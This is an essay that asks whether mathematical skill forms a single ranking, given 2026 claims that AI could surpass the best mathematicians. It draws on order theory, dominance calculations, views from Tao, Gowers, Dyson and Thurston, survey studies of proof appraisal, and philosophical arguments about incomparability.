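# Is there a single ordering of mathematical skill? What "better than a leading mathematician" can mean

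## What a ranking of mathematicians assumes

A ranking of mathematicians orders them by how good they are at mathematics. Universities rank mathematicians when they hire, committees rank them when they award the Fields Medal (perhaps the most prestigious prize in the subject), and journalists rank them in passing. For instance, Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* describes Terence Tao of UCLA as widely considered the finest mathematician in the world.

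In 2026 the comparison expanded to include AI. On 20 August a photo caption in The Irish Times' *A golden age of mathematics may be at hand* stated that AI "has matched the best human maths brains and could soon outdo them". Four weeks earlier Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was about to join OpenAI's safety team, had made a stronger claim. He told the newsletter Understanding AI, in *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do".

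Neither statement makes sense unless mathematicians can be ranked. For a machine to outdo the best mathematician, there has to be a best one and a way to tell that the machine is now better. Chess players can be ranked by who wins more over enough games. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, compared mathematics to chess in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, before the results of 2026. Chess computers improved until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, and Buzzard argued that mathematics had not yet had its moment of that kind, which would be a computer proving a theorem that no human can prove. That is a good test of proving theorems, but it shows who is the better mathematician only if proving theorems is what makes one mathematician better than another, and mathematicians do many other things.

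### Five kinds of work

One can compare mathematicians on at least five dimensions: problem-solving, proof technique, conjecture, theory-building and exposition. Prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on), provide a small example of each.

Problem-solving is finding the idea that settles a question somebody has already asked. For example, someone might ask whether a thousand whole numbers in a row can contain no primes. If N is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 1001, then 2 divides N + 2, 3 divides N + 3, and so on up to N + 1001, so none of these thousand consecutive numbers is prime. Solving this requires no theory, and the only difficulty is thinking of N.

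Proof technique is skill with the methods that turn an idea into an argument without gaps, including a sense of where each method fails. Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying any finite list of them together and adding one, which gives a number with a prime factor missing from the list. A student can adapt this proof to the primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 (3, 7, 11 and so on), but the same adaptation fails for remainder 1, because the product of two numbers with remainder 3 has remainder 1, as in 3 × 7 = 21. A mathematician with good technique notices this problem early and tries a different method.

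Conjecture means framing a statement worth trying to prove before anyone knows whether it is true. For example, a quarter of the numbers up to 100 are prime, but only about 7.8 per cent of the numbers up to a million are, and someone could guess the law behind that decline without proving it. The most famous guess of this sort is the Riemann hypothesis, which limits how far the primes can deviate from their expected distribution. Bernhard Riemann put it forward in 1859, and the conjecture is his regardless of who gets credit for proving it. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* recounts that mathematicians spent 167 years trying to prove it before Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced, in November 2026, a proof found with the company's Claude system.

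Theory-building is the invention of new definitions and frameworks. For example, numbers of the form a + b√−5, with a and b whole, can factor in more than one way. 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down any further. In the nineteenth century Ernst Kummer and Richard Dedekind restored unique factorisation, and much of their achievement was in defining new objects, now called ideals, which split into primes in exactly one way.

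Exposition is making mathematics understandable to other people. Euclid's argument fits in a sentence, and a schoolchild who reads it can see why there are infinitely many primes. In September 2026, OpenAI released a manuscript at the other extreme, a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof but had learned next to nothing from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said, "The paper is not written for humans."

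Someone could reasonably choose a different list from these five. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* emphasises judgement, the ability to tell a correct but boring result from one that changes how people think about a whole area. Judgement could be a sixth dimension, but here it counts as part of conjecture, since picking questions worth asking draws on much the same taste.

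Problem-solving and theory-building also overlap. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes an interview in which Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or a new link between distant areas. If they are right, a great solver of such problems would also have to be a theory-builder. This overlap may be part of why one overall reputation seemed good enough for so long.

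Proof is the only one of these kinds of work that a machine can check. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel checks the steps against basic logical axioms, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended one, as James Maynard of Oxford cautioned about the Riemann proof in a news report reprinted in the Off the Kuff blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. No comparable program exists for judging whether a definition is fruitful or an explanation clear. Some columns of any comparison will therefore be much easier to fill in than others, but that is no reason to think they matter more.

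### What counts as an order

"Taller than" is transitive, meaning that if Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Cy, then Ann is taller than Cy. Any two people can also be compared by height, since either one is taller or they tie. A ranking with both properties is a total order, or a total preorder if it allows ties.

"Is an ancestor of" is also transitive, but it doesn't order every pair of people. Neither you nor your cousin is the other's ancestor. A consistent ranking that may leave some pairs unranked is called a partial order. Being unranked is different from being tied. If two people are tied for height, anyone taller than one is also taller than the other, but your mother is your ancestor and not your cousin's. Two things are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

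Some relations are not transitive. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. These results form a cycle, so the three can't be ranked from best to worst.

Suppose three pupils are compared on two dimensions, an algebra exam and a geometry exam. Pia gets 8 in algebra and 6 in geometry, Quentin gets 7 and 6, and Rosa gets 5 and 9. Each pair of marks is a profile, the list of a person's standings on all the dimensions. One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Pia's profile dominates Quentin's, but neither Pia's nor Rosa's dominates the other, because Pia did better in algebra and Rosa did better in geometry.

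The usual way to force a decision is to give each profile a scalar score, a single number, and compare the numbers. If we add the marks, Pia has 14, Quentin 13 and Rosa 14. If we count geometry double, they have 20, 19 and 23. The weighting, which is how much each exam counts, decides here whether Rosa ties with Pia or beats her, but it cannot put Quentin above Pia unless one of the exams counts negatively. Any scalar score guarantees a total order, with no incomparable pairs and no cycles, because numbers themselves have one. This holds even for numbers unrelated to mathematical skill, such as the pupils' shoe sizes.

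A member of a group is maximal if nobody is better than them, and greatest if they are better than everybody else. If only dominance counts as being better, Pia and Rosa are both maximal and the class has no greatest member, so "the best pupil" refers to nobody. A newspaper that promises a machine better than the best mathematician assumes that there is a greatest mathematician, or at least a group of people who tie for the top.

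### Three mathematicians on paper

Here are three mathematicians with marks from 0 to 10.

| | Problem-solving | Proof technique | Conjecture | Theory-building | Exposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The numbers are invented and, unless stated otherwise, show only order. A's 9 for problem-solving ranks A above B, who has 7, and C, who has 5. The scores don't show that A leads B by as much as B leads C, or that A's 6 for theory-building represents as much skill as B's 6 for technique. Adding the scores in a row requires assuming both.

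A is best at solving hard, well-posed problems. B is best at guessing what might be true, while C builds frameworks and can explain them. None of the three matches or beats another on every skill. If real mathematicians who are good at one of these skills tend to be good at all of them, profiles this uneven will be rare and a single score will lose little information.

The predictions about AI require rather different things of an ordering. *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) quotes a blog post that Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. He wrote that human mathematicians were now "dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities". This claim is about proving, so it concerns at most the first two columns, and someone who accepts it could still send students to C.

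Tsimerman's forecast covers everything professional mathematicians currently do. Understanding AI reports that he doubts theory-building will be an exception, and counts him among those who think AI could become better than people at all mathematical tasks, which might include asking interesting questions and explaining the answers. This is a forecast of dominance, meaning superiority at every task. It is a much bolder claim about machines than the caption about the "best human maths brains", but it assumes very little about the ordering, because a system that beat A, B and C in every column would rank first under any weighting that gave each column some positive weight. The caption assumes more, since it requires a top place among humans, which dominance alone does not determine in this table.

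### Three doubts about a single ranking

People who distrust rankings of mathematicians tend to treat three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. Each claim is stronger than the one before because it rules out more of what an ordinary ranking offers.

The mildest is that no single weighting is privileged. Mathematicians do weigh the work differently. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis describes the scoring rules he thinks the profession runs on: definitions earn zero points, exposition counts negative, and the best jobs go to the people who proved the hardest theorems. Bessis is attacking this system, so his rules are probably caricature, but he can quote G. H. Hardy, the English number theorist, who described exposition as work for second-rate minds. (A negative weight is odd, because a mathematician who got better at explaining and stayed the same at everything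 else would drop in the ranking.) William Thurston, a celebrated geometer, came close to the reverse view in a 1994 essay that Understanding AI discusses. He thought the whole business of mathematicians was finding ways for people to understand mathematics. Tao similarly argued in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October 2026 that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, according to The Indian Express's *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

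However, disagreement like this is fairly weak evidence. Hardy may have been wrong. Even if nobody is wrong and no weighting is privileged, a committee can still pick one by vote and use it to rank everybody. That ranking would be partly a convention, but complete and consistent.

A stronger claim is that some pairs are unranked, meaning that neither A nor C is better than the other and they are not equally good. This claim doesn't follow from the absence of a privileged weighting without a further premise, for example that one mathematician is better than another only when every reasonable weighting agrees. Somebody who thinks that a vote or a convention of the field can settle what "better" means will reject that premise. The converse inference is safer, because a privileged weighting would rank or tie every pair, so a single incomparable pair is enough to show that there isn't one. If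 some pairs are incomparable, the ranking is a partial order. Some comparisons still hold, they never contradict one another, and any finite group has at least one maximal member.

The strongest claim is that "better than" can run in a cycle, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A. Incomparable pairs are not evidence for this, because every pair in the cycle has a winner. A cycle also needs a single rule, applied in the same way to each pair. If A beats B at solving problems, B beats C at conjecture and C beats A at exposition, the results only look like a cycle, because the standard of comparison has changed twice. Where a single rule does produce a cycle, no scalar score can reproduce its verdicts, and none of the three is maximal, since each loses to another. A machine could then beat whichever of the three was considered the best and still lose to one of the other two.

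## The different ways of being good at mathematics

Mathematicians have long distinguished different kinds of good work. One of the longest lists is Terence Tao's: *What Is Good Mathematics?* (2007) gives twenty-one meanings of "good mathematics" and ends with "etc., etc." The list includes all five columns in the table of A, B and C in some form: solving a major problem, mastering or inventing techniques, building a theory, explaining, and "vision", by which Tao meant something like a fruitful set of conjectures. It also includes applications to other sciences, teaching, taste in choosing research goals, and public relations. Some entries describe the finished work, which might be rigorous, beautiful, deep, or definitive (the last word on a topic).

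Tao concluded that mathematical quality is "high-dimensional" and "lacks an obvious canonical total ordering". This is close to the claim that no weighting is privileged. He didn't claim that some achievements are incomparable, and the word "obvious" allows for an ordering that nobody has noticed yet. He thought mathematicians weigh the qualities differently partly because fields at different stages need different things, and partly because each school attracts people with similar tastes. He also thought that different people excel in different styles of mathematics.

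Tao warned against pursuing one or two of these qualities at the expense of the rest. He imagined a field full of astounding conjectures that nobody has any hope of proving. In another, people solve unrelated problems with ad hoc methods and never find a common theme. In a third, they keep restating old results in ever more technical frameworks without any new breakthroughs. Such fields look busy for a while, but they risk losing their relevance and failing to attract young mathematicians. Tao admitted that the examples were hypothetical and somewhat exaggerated, so they aren't evidence that any field has declined this way. But they suggest a problem with fixed weightings. The value of one more conjecture depends on how many the field already has, so a department full of people like B would gain more from hiring A than from hiring another B.

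Tao thought that treating all contributions as equally important would leave mathematics without direction and waste money, attention and journal space. He wanted each field to have a partial, changing consensus about what to value most. A young field might put more emphasis on conjectures and experiments, and a mature one on systematic theory. Such a consensus still ranks mathematical work, but only within one field at one time.

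### Tao's correction about graduate students

Most of Tao's essay is about pieces of mathematics rather than the mathematicians a ranking would compare. He wrote more directly about people in September 2024, after trying OpenAI's new model o1 on a problem in complex analysis. With many hints, o1 reached a correct and well-written solution, but it didn't produce the key ideas by itself and made some serious mistakes. In a Mastodon post, Tao compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student.

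Tao later posted a correction, apologising for implying that one could classify students by a static, one-dimensional level of "competence". He wrote that contributing to an existing research project is a relatively minor part of graduate study. A student who isn't especially good at it but excels in creativity, independence, curiosity or exposition can become a far more successful mathematician than one who is merely proficient at assigned technical tasks. He also pointed out that students can become good at things they once struggled with. He thought the AI models of the time had no such capacity for long-term growth, so fixed measures of performance made sense for them but not for students.

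The correction does not change Tao's verdict on o1. A single mark may be enough to compare a model and a student at the narrow job of helping with a research problem. He objected to treating that mark as the student's overall level.

### One theorem, several kinds of contribution

The history of Szemerédi's theorem, a long case study in Tao's essay, shows how differently people can contribute to the same piece of mathematics. The theorem is about arithmetic progressions, which are lists of numbers with equal steps, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Roughly, any set that contains a positive share, however small, of the whole numbers also contains arithmetic progressions of every finite length.

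Paul Erdős and Pál Turán proposed this as a conjecture in 1936. Bartel van der Waerden had already proved that if you colour the whole numbers with finitely many colours, one of the colours contains arbitrarily long progressions, but his proof gave only enormous estimates of how far you might have to look. Tao credits Erdős and Turán with good taste for pursuing that question of size. In 1946 Felix Behrend constructed a set that refuted their most ambitious conjecture and ruled out many elementary approaches to the others. Klaus Roth proved the case of progressions of length three in 1953.

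Endre Szemerédi proved the result for progressions of length four in 1969 and for every length in 1975. Tao calls the proof a technical tour de force, but also remarkably intricate and hard to comprehend. In 1977 Hillel Furstenberg found a completely different proof using ergodic theory, which studies the long-run behaviour of systems that change step by step. He translated the set of numbers into a region of such a system, so that finding a progression became finding a point that returns to the region at equal intervals. He and others used this method to prove many more theorems, some of which had no elementary proof when Tao wrote. Furstenberg also wrote a book that set out the basic theory and helped the area grow.

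Erdős and Turán framed the conjecture, Szemerédi had the technique to prove it, and Furstenberg built a theory around it and explained that theory to others. Which of them was the best mathematician depends on which contribution counts most. Choosing Szemerédi because the theorem has his name assumes that the first proof does. Each of them also did more than one thing. Szemerédi's proof, for example, included a lemma for approximating very large networks by simple models, and other mathematicians have found a great many uses for it.

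Tao concluded from this history that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds, which gives some support to a single scale. The work on Szemerédi's theorem, for example, helped Ben Green and Tao prove that the primes contain arbitrarily long progressions, even though the primes thin out too much for the theorem to apply directly. Tao tentatively conjectured that there may be a universal notion of quality, and that the items on his list are different routes to new mathematics or different stages of the same story.

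If Tao is right, we could in principle rank results by how much good mathematics they lead to, though he acknowledged that this would be hard to do before the later mathematics exists. Ranking people this way would be even harder, because someone would have to decide how much of Green and Tao's theorem to credit to Szemerédi, how much to Furstenberg, and so on.

### Problem-solvers and theory-builders

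In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers divided mathematicians into two types, those whose central aim is to solve problems and those who care more about building and understanding theories. As a test, he offered the statements that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, and that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians would see some truth in both, but Gowers thought many would agree more strongly with one than the other.

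Gowers's example of a theory-builder is Michael Atiyah, who told an interviewer in 1984 that he had practically never started with a problem he wanted to solve. He talked to people, followed up connections and let questions emerge. Gowers contrasted him with Erdős, who left an enormous number of problems and solutions but is less associated with developing theory.

A result of Erdős's about networks shows that a problem-solver can contribute a method as well as an answer. His method shows that a party of a hundred people can have no group of ten who all know one another and no group of ten who are all strangers, without describing such a party. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair know each other. Ten people form 45 pairs, so the chance that all 45 tosses come out the same way is 2/2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten people from a hundred,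 so the expected number of groups whose tosses all match is about 0.98. If every possible set of tosses produced at least one such group, the expected number would be at least one, so some set of tosses must produce none.

Gowers says this result is famous because it opened the way for probabilistic arguments throughout combinatorics, the area this problem belongs to, and that its difficulty and direct applications had little to do with its fame. Mathematicians learn a rough principle from the proof, which is that when you want an evenly spread structure, you should try choosing it at random. He argues that such principles organise combinatorics the way deep general theorems organise more theoretical subjects.

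Gowers defended combinatorics because he thought theory-building subjects were more fashionable. David Bessis described nearly the opposite bias when he wrote that the profession gives zero points for definitions. Both could be right, since mathematicians might admire theoretical subjects and still reward the hardest theorems within them. People who rank mathematicians have usually been trained in one culture or the other. This worried Gowers, because mathematicians from one culture often make decisions about the careers of people from the other.

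The physicist Freeman Dyson (2009) made a similar division in *Birds and Frogs*, between birds, who survey mathematics from above and look for unifying ideas, and frogs, who stay in the mud and solve problems one at a time. He wrote that it is "stupid to claim that birds are better than frogs", or the reverse, because mathematics needs both. But needing both doesn't rule out comparing them, just as people can compare the players in an orchestra that also needs second violins. Zeilberger (2009), in *Opinion 95*, replied that mathematics needs good beavers most of all, so Dyson's division didn't settle how many types there are.

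Dyson's descriptions of people he knew are more useful. His example of a frog was Abram Besicovitch, who became famous for his work on the Kakeya problem. The problem asks for the smallest area a needle of length one can cover while turning through a full circle, and surprisingly, the area can be as small as you like. His example of a bird was Hermann Weyl, who invented gauge fields in 1918 while trying to unify gravity and electromagnetism. Einstein rejected the theory, but in 1929 Weyl realised that gauge fields fitted quantum mechanics much better. It is hard to imagine a test that would give these two achievements comparable marks.

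Srinivasa Ramanujan and Alexander Grothendieck differed even more sharply. Ramanujan, who was largely self-taught, filled notebooks with formulas and wrote down few proofs. In 1916 he studied the coefficients you get by multiplying out x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴ and so on. They begin 1, −24, 252, −1472, 4830, −6048, and the second times the third equals the sixth. Ramanujan conjectured that if two positions have no common factor, multiplying their coefficients gives the coefficient at the product of the positions. He also conjectured a limit on the size of the coefficients in prime positions.

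Louis Mordell proved the multiplication rule a year later, but Pierre Deligne proved the limit only in 1974, using a theory that Grothendieck and his collaborators had built. Grothendieck worked in such general terms that, according to a well-known story, when asked for an example of a prime number he suggested 57, which is 3 × 19. Ramanujan would not have made that mistake, but he didn't build anything like Grothendieck's theory.

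### Understanding as the product

Thurston's emphasis on understanding might suggest a single scale for all these people, on which the better mathematician is the one who helps people understand more. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, Thurston (1994) was replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whom he accused of projecting mathematics onto a one-dimensional scale from speculation to rigour. He wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken caused controversy when they used a massive computation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston's explanation was that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, even if they didn't doubt it.

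But understanding, as he describes it, is difficult to measure. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative, including the slope of a graph, the speed of a moving object, a rule for manipulating symbols, and what you see when you look at a curve under a stronger and stronger microscope. A student who learns one of these can still learn from the others. If one mathematician gives people a new picture of an idea and another gives them a new way to calculate with it, both have increased understanding, but there is no obvious unit for comparing the amounts.

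How much an explanation conveys also depends on the audience. Thurston observed that specialists can often explain an important new proof to each other in minutes, while the same proof takes an hour in a talk and fifteen or twenty pages in a paper. People in other subfields may not follow it at all. A mathematician could be the best expositor for specialists and a poor one for everybody else, so there may be more than one ordering even for exposition alone.

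### How mathematicians judge proofs

Most of this evidence comes from eminent mathematicians describing their own profession, and people aren't always reliable about the reasons for their judgements. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, tested Tao's claim about dimensions by surveying 255 mathematicians (146 PhD students, 23 postdocs and 86 faculty members). Each participant thought of a proof they had recently read or refereed and rated from one to five how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. The adjectives included "deep", "beautiful", "tedious", "useful" and "careless".

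The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for groups of ratings that tend to rise and fall together. For example, if you measure the arms, legs and shoulders of thousands of men, most of the measurements are correlated, and a single factor for body size explains much of the variation. If people simply judged proofs as good or bad, one might expect a similar factor for overall quality.

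The analysis produced five factors, which together accounted for 44.7 per cent of the variation. Inglis and Aberdein set one aside because it consisted of words like "crude" and "flimsy" that hardly anyone used for their chosen proof. The other four, which they named aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision, were only weakly related to one another. Ratings of "beautiful" correlated strongly with ratings of "elegant" (0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all with ratings of "simple" (0.08), although many mathematicians have claimed that beautiful proofs are simple.

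Four is far fewer than twenty-one but still more than one. A sceptic could still ask about the factor the researchers set aside, since "careless", "weak" and "worthless" sound like words for plain badness. The participants chose proofs they had read or refereed, so terrible proofs were probably rare. If the study had included failed homework, a single scale from bad to good might have explained more of the ratings. One scale could separate students from professionals quite well but be much less useful for comparing leading mathematicians.

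Each participant in that study rated a different proof, so the study couldn't show whether they would agree about the same one. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, gave 112 mathematicians the same short proof to read. The theorem states that if finitely many points in a plane don't all lie on one line, then some line passes through exactly two of them. The proof takes all the lines through at least two of the points, and chooses one of these lines and one of the points off it that are as close together as possible. If the line contained three of the points, two of them would be on the same side of the spot nearest the chosen point (one might be exactly on that spot). The line from the chosen point to the farther of those two would then pass even closer to the nearer one, contradicting the choice of the closest line and point.

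The proof came from *Proofs from THE BOOK*, a collection of supposedly perfect proofs inspired by Erdős, and the editors had called it "simply the best". Participants rated it on twenty adjectives, four for each of the four dimensions and four that the researchers expected few people to choose. On aesthetics, 60.4 per cent rated it below the midpoint of the scale and 31.5 per cent above. Ratings on the other three dimensions also varied widely. The researchers found three clusters of participants, the largest of which, with 51 people, thought the proof was attractive, precise, useful and not very intricate. Another cluster, of 36 people, gave it low ratings on everything. Neither research area nor career stage predicted people's ratings.

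Inglis and Aberdein acknowledge that they studied only one proof, and their aesthetic scale used the words "ingenious", "inspired", "profound" and "striking". Someone could find a short proof lovely without thinking it profound. The result still creates a problem for ranking besides the choice of weights. If judges can disagree this much about half a page of geometry, they might also disagree about whether A deserves a 4 or an 8 for exposition. Marks for problem-solving are probably more reliable, since a proof either settles the question or doesn't.

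When mathematicians do agree about beauty, they may not have reached their opinions independently. In a later experiment, reported in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians' aesthetic judgements tend to conform to those of other people. A mathematician may therefore have a reputation for beautiful work partly because people have heard others call it beautiful.

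### Do the dimensions have to be separate?

One might object that these aren't really different skills, because people build theories to solve problems and good explanations help others find new theorems. Cook's *Problem solvers and theory builders* quotes Michael Harris's book *Mathematics without Apologies* on the first point. Harris argues that curiosity about problems guides the growth of theories, and that even Grothendieck and Robert Langlands, two of the most ambitious theory-builders, aimed everything they built at specific problems with ancient roots. The history of Szemerédi's theorem supports the second point, since Furstenberg's book helped his field grow.

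All of this can be true even if the skills are different. Long jumpers practise sprinting because they need to run fast, but the fastest runner in a club isn't always the best jumper. For the purpose of ranking, two dimensions are separate if one person is ahead of another on the first but behind on the second. If everyone came in the same order on both, one of the dimensions would be redundant. A strong correlation between the skills makes such pairs of people less common, but they can still exist.

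Ramanujan and Grothendieck are a fairly clear example of such a pair, at least in what they achieved. Whether they also differed in ability is less certain. Gowers says his labels describe people's priorities, so perhaps Erdős could have built great theories if he had wanted to. Dyson's account of himself suggests that the difference isn't always a matter of choice or encouragement. Weyl welcomed him to Princeton hoping he would become a bird, but he remained "obstinately a frog". This is one person's recollection, but it fits Tao's view that mathematicians have different talents as well as different tastes.

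A single measure of mathematical skill could count theories only for the problems they help solve, but we would still have to weigh theory-building against problem-solving. Grothendieck would get no separate credit for building his theory, only credit for results that people proved using it, such as the bound Ramanujan conjectured. Deligne found the proof of that bound, so we would have to decide how to divide the credit between them.

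## When one mathematician is better in every respect, and when neither is better

To divide the credit between Grothendieck and Deligne, we have to weigh a theory against a proof. We don't need to weigh anything if one mathematician dominates another, meaning that she is ahead on at least one dimension and behind on none. She is then better however much each dimension counts, as long as they all count for something.

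Dominance depends only on who is ahead in each skill, so it applies to the invented marks for A, B and C. A has 9, 8, 3, 6 and 4 for problem-solving, proof technique, conjecture, theory-building and exposition, in that order. B has 7, 6, 9, 4 and 6, and C has 5, 4, 7, 9 and 8. A is ahead of B in every skill except conjecture and exposition. A is ahead of C only in problem-solving and proof technique. B is ahead of C in every skill except theory-building and exposition. None of the three dominates another, so all three are maximal and none is greatest.

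Now add a fourth mathematician, D, with scores of 6, 7, 3, 5 and 4. A dominates D, because the two tie in conjecture and exposition and A is better in everything else. But B doesn't dominate D, because D has better technique and builds better theories. C doesn't dominate D either. B and D are unranked rather than tied, since A dominates D but not B.

### How quickly dominance runs out

Mathematicians can be unranked, as A, B and C are, without anyone picking the marks to make them so. Suppose that 1,000 mathematicians have no ties and that their order in each column is random and independent of their order in the others. For any two of them, the first is ahead in all five columns with probability (1/2)^5, or 1/32, and the second has the same chance. One therefore dominates the other with probability 1/16, and neither dominates with probability 15/16.

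With d dimensions, the probability that one of two people is better in every dimension is 2 × (1/2)ᵈ, or 2¹⁻ᵈ. For the twenty-one meanings on Tao's list, it would be less than one in a million. With five dimensions, each pair has a 1/16 chance of being ranked this way, so if three people are picked at random, the chance that no pair can be ranked, as with A, B and C, is at least 13/16.

We can also work out how many of the 1,000 would be undominated. Let M(n, d) be the expected number of people, out of n, whom nobody dominates on d dimensions. With one dimension, only the top person qualifies, so M(n, 1) = 1. With more dimensions, suppose we rank everyone by problem-solving, best first. Nobody ranked below the person in place k can dominate them, because everyone below is worse at solving problems. So this person is dominated exactly when someone ranked above them also beats them on every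 other dimension.

Among the first k people in the line, we expect M(k, d − 1) to be undominated on the other d − 1 dimensions. Because the columns are independent, the person in place k is as likely as any of the k to be one of them, so the chance is M(k, d − 1)/k. Adding up these chances along the line gives

M(n, d) = M(1, d − 1)/1 + M(2, d − 1)/2 + … + M(n, d − 1)/n.

For two dimensions, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5. Feeding each answer back into the formula gives the values for higher dimensions.

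| Dimensions | Chance that one of two people dominates the other | Expected number undominated among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 28.8 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 76.5 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 157.5 |

With five independent dimensions, about 157 of the 1,000 would be maximal. A greatest member would have to rank first in all five, and the chance that anyone does is 1,000 × (1/1,000)⁵, or one in a trillion.

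The best expositor of the thousand is undominated even if she comes last in everything else, so being undominated doesn't show that someone is strong overall. Dominance still ranks a fair number of pairs, since the average member of the thousand is dominated by about 31 others. Real skills are probably correlated, which would make dominance more common and the undominated group smaller.

### Comparisons that dominance misses

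Dominance can't be all that people mean by "better". Ramanujan wrote down few proofs, so a diligent graduate student might well have better proof technique than he did. If so, Ramanujan doesn't dominate the student, but people would still call him the better mathematician.

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, gives a similar case about creativity. She compares Mozart with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Mozart is obviously more creative, even though one composes and the other sculpts. She thinks we can almost always compare a "notable" example of one kind with a "nominal" example of another. This rules out a common reason for refusing to rank mathematicians, that people who do different things can't be compared. A great mathematician of either kind, theory-builder or problem-solver, is better than a mediocre one of the other kind.

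Economists use a rule very like dominance, by which one outcome is Pareto-better than another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, treats this rule as a sufficient but partial criterion for being better, and the same seems right for dominance among mathematicians. If one mathematician dominates another, we should accept that the first is better, but one may still be better when neither dominates.

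So even though neither A nor C dominates the other, one may still be better overall, or they may be equally good.

### The small-improvement argument

Philosophers have argued that two things can be unequal even though neither is better. To apply the argument to A and C, imagine A+, who is exactly like A but slightly better at solving problems. The argument has three premises.

1. A is neither a better nor a worse mathematician than C.
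2. A+ is a better mathematician than A.
3. A+ is not a better mathematician than C.

Suppose A and C were equally good. Then anyone better than A would also be better than C. By the second premise A+ is better than A, so A+ would be better than C, which contradicts the third premise. So A and C aren't equally good, and by the first premise neither is better.

Chang credits Ronald de Sousa with introducing the argument in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, R. Duncan Luce had published a version about preferences in 1958 and attributed it to Howard Raiffa. In the best-known example, from Joseph Raz, someone chooses between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and a slightly better legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, imagines a Mozart who lived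 a little longer and wrote another Requiem and a couple more operas. This Mozart would be a better artist than the real one but not necessarily better than Michelangelo.

The second premise looks safe, because A+ dominates A. Chang warns that improving one feature of something can make the whole worse, as more pleasure might make a life less balanced. But it's hard to see how this could happen to A, who loses nothing and can leave the extra skill unused.

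The other two premises depend on how we judge the pair. Someone who looks at the marks and thinks that C is plainly better will reject the first premise, and the argument gives them no reason to change their mind. Chang therefore offers an abstract version that doesn't require us to judge any particular pair. Her example involves adding dollars to a salary, but the same reasoning applies to mathematicians.

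Suppose we measure problem-solving by how many of 10,000 varied research problems someone could solve, and keep A's other skills fixed. A would be worse than C if A could solve none of them, and presumably better if A could solve all of them. Suppose also that two extra problems are never enough to turn a mathematician who is worse than C into one who is better. Then at some number in between, A must be neither better nor worse than C, because otherwise a single extra problem would take A from worse to better. But A and C can't be equal there. If they were equal when A could solve 6,000 problems, A would be worse at 5,999 and better at 6,001, which contradicts the assumption about two extra problems.

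I find the assumption about two problems plausible but not obvious. An extra two millimetres of height can make the shorter of two people the taller one, and someone who believes in a single ordering can say that mathematical skill works the same way.

### Maybe we just don't know

The simplest response to the argument is that either one of A and C is better or they are exactly equal, and we can't tell which. Suppose you carry a heavy suitcase in each hand, and neither feels heavier. Someone slips a paperback into the left one, and still neither feels heavier. It would be wrong to conclude that the original suitcases were neither equal nor unequal in weight, because a set of scales would show which they were. Our judgements about A, A+ and C might be just as imprecise.

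Some philosophers also think that language guarantees a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument that, for any comparative such as "taller" or "better", logic requires one of any two things to be at least as tall or as good as the other. If the argument is right, one of the three premises must be false, whatever our intuitions.

Chang has two replies. In the first, you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but still not better than the coffee. You can hardly fail to know which drink tastes better to you, so the argument seems to succeed here. But nobody has the same authority about who is the better mathematician, so the example shows at most that some things are unranked.

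Her second reply is closer to the case of A and C. An appointments committee compares the talent that two philosophers, Aye and Bea, have shown in their writing. The members read everything, argue about it and ask for opinions from around the world, then conclude that neither has shown more talent. Chang says they have positive evidence for this conclusion, not just a lack of evidence that one is ahead. She thinks such judgements are very common, and that anyone who considers them all mistaken should explain why we keep making the same mistake.

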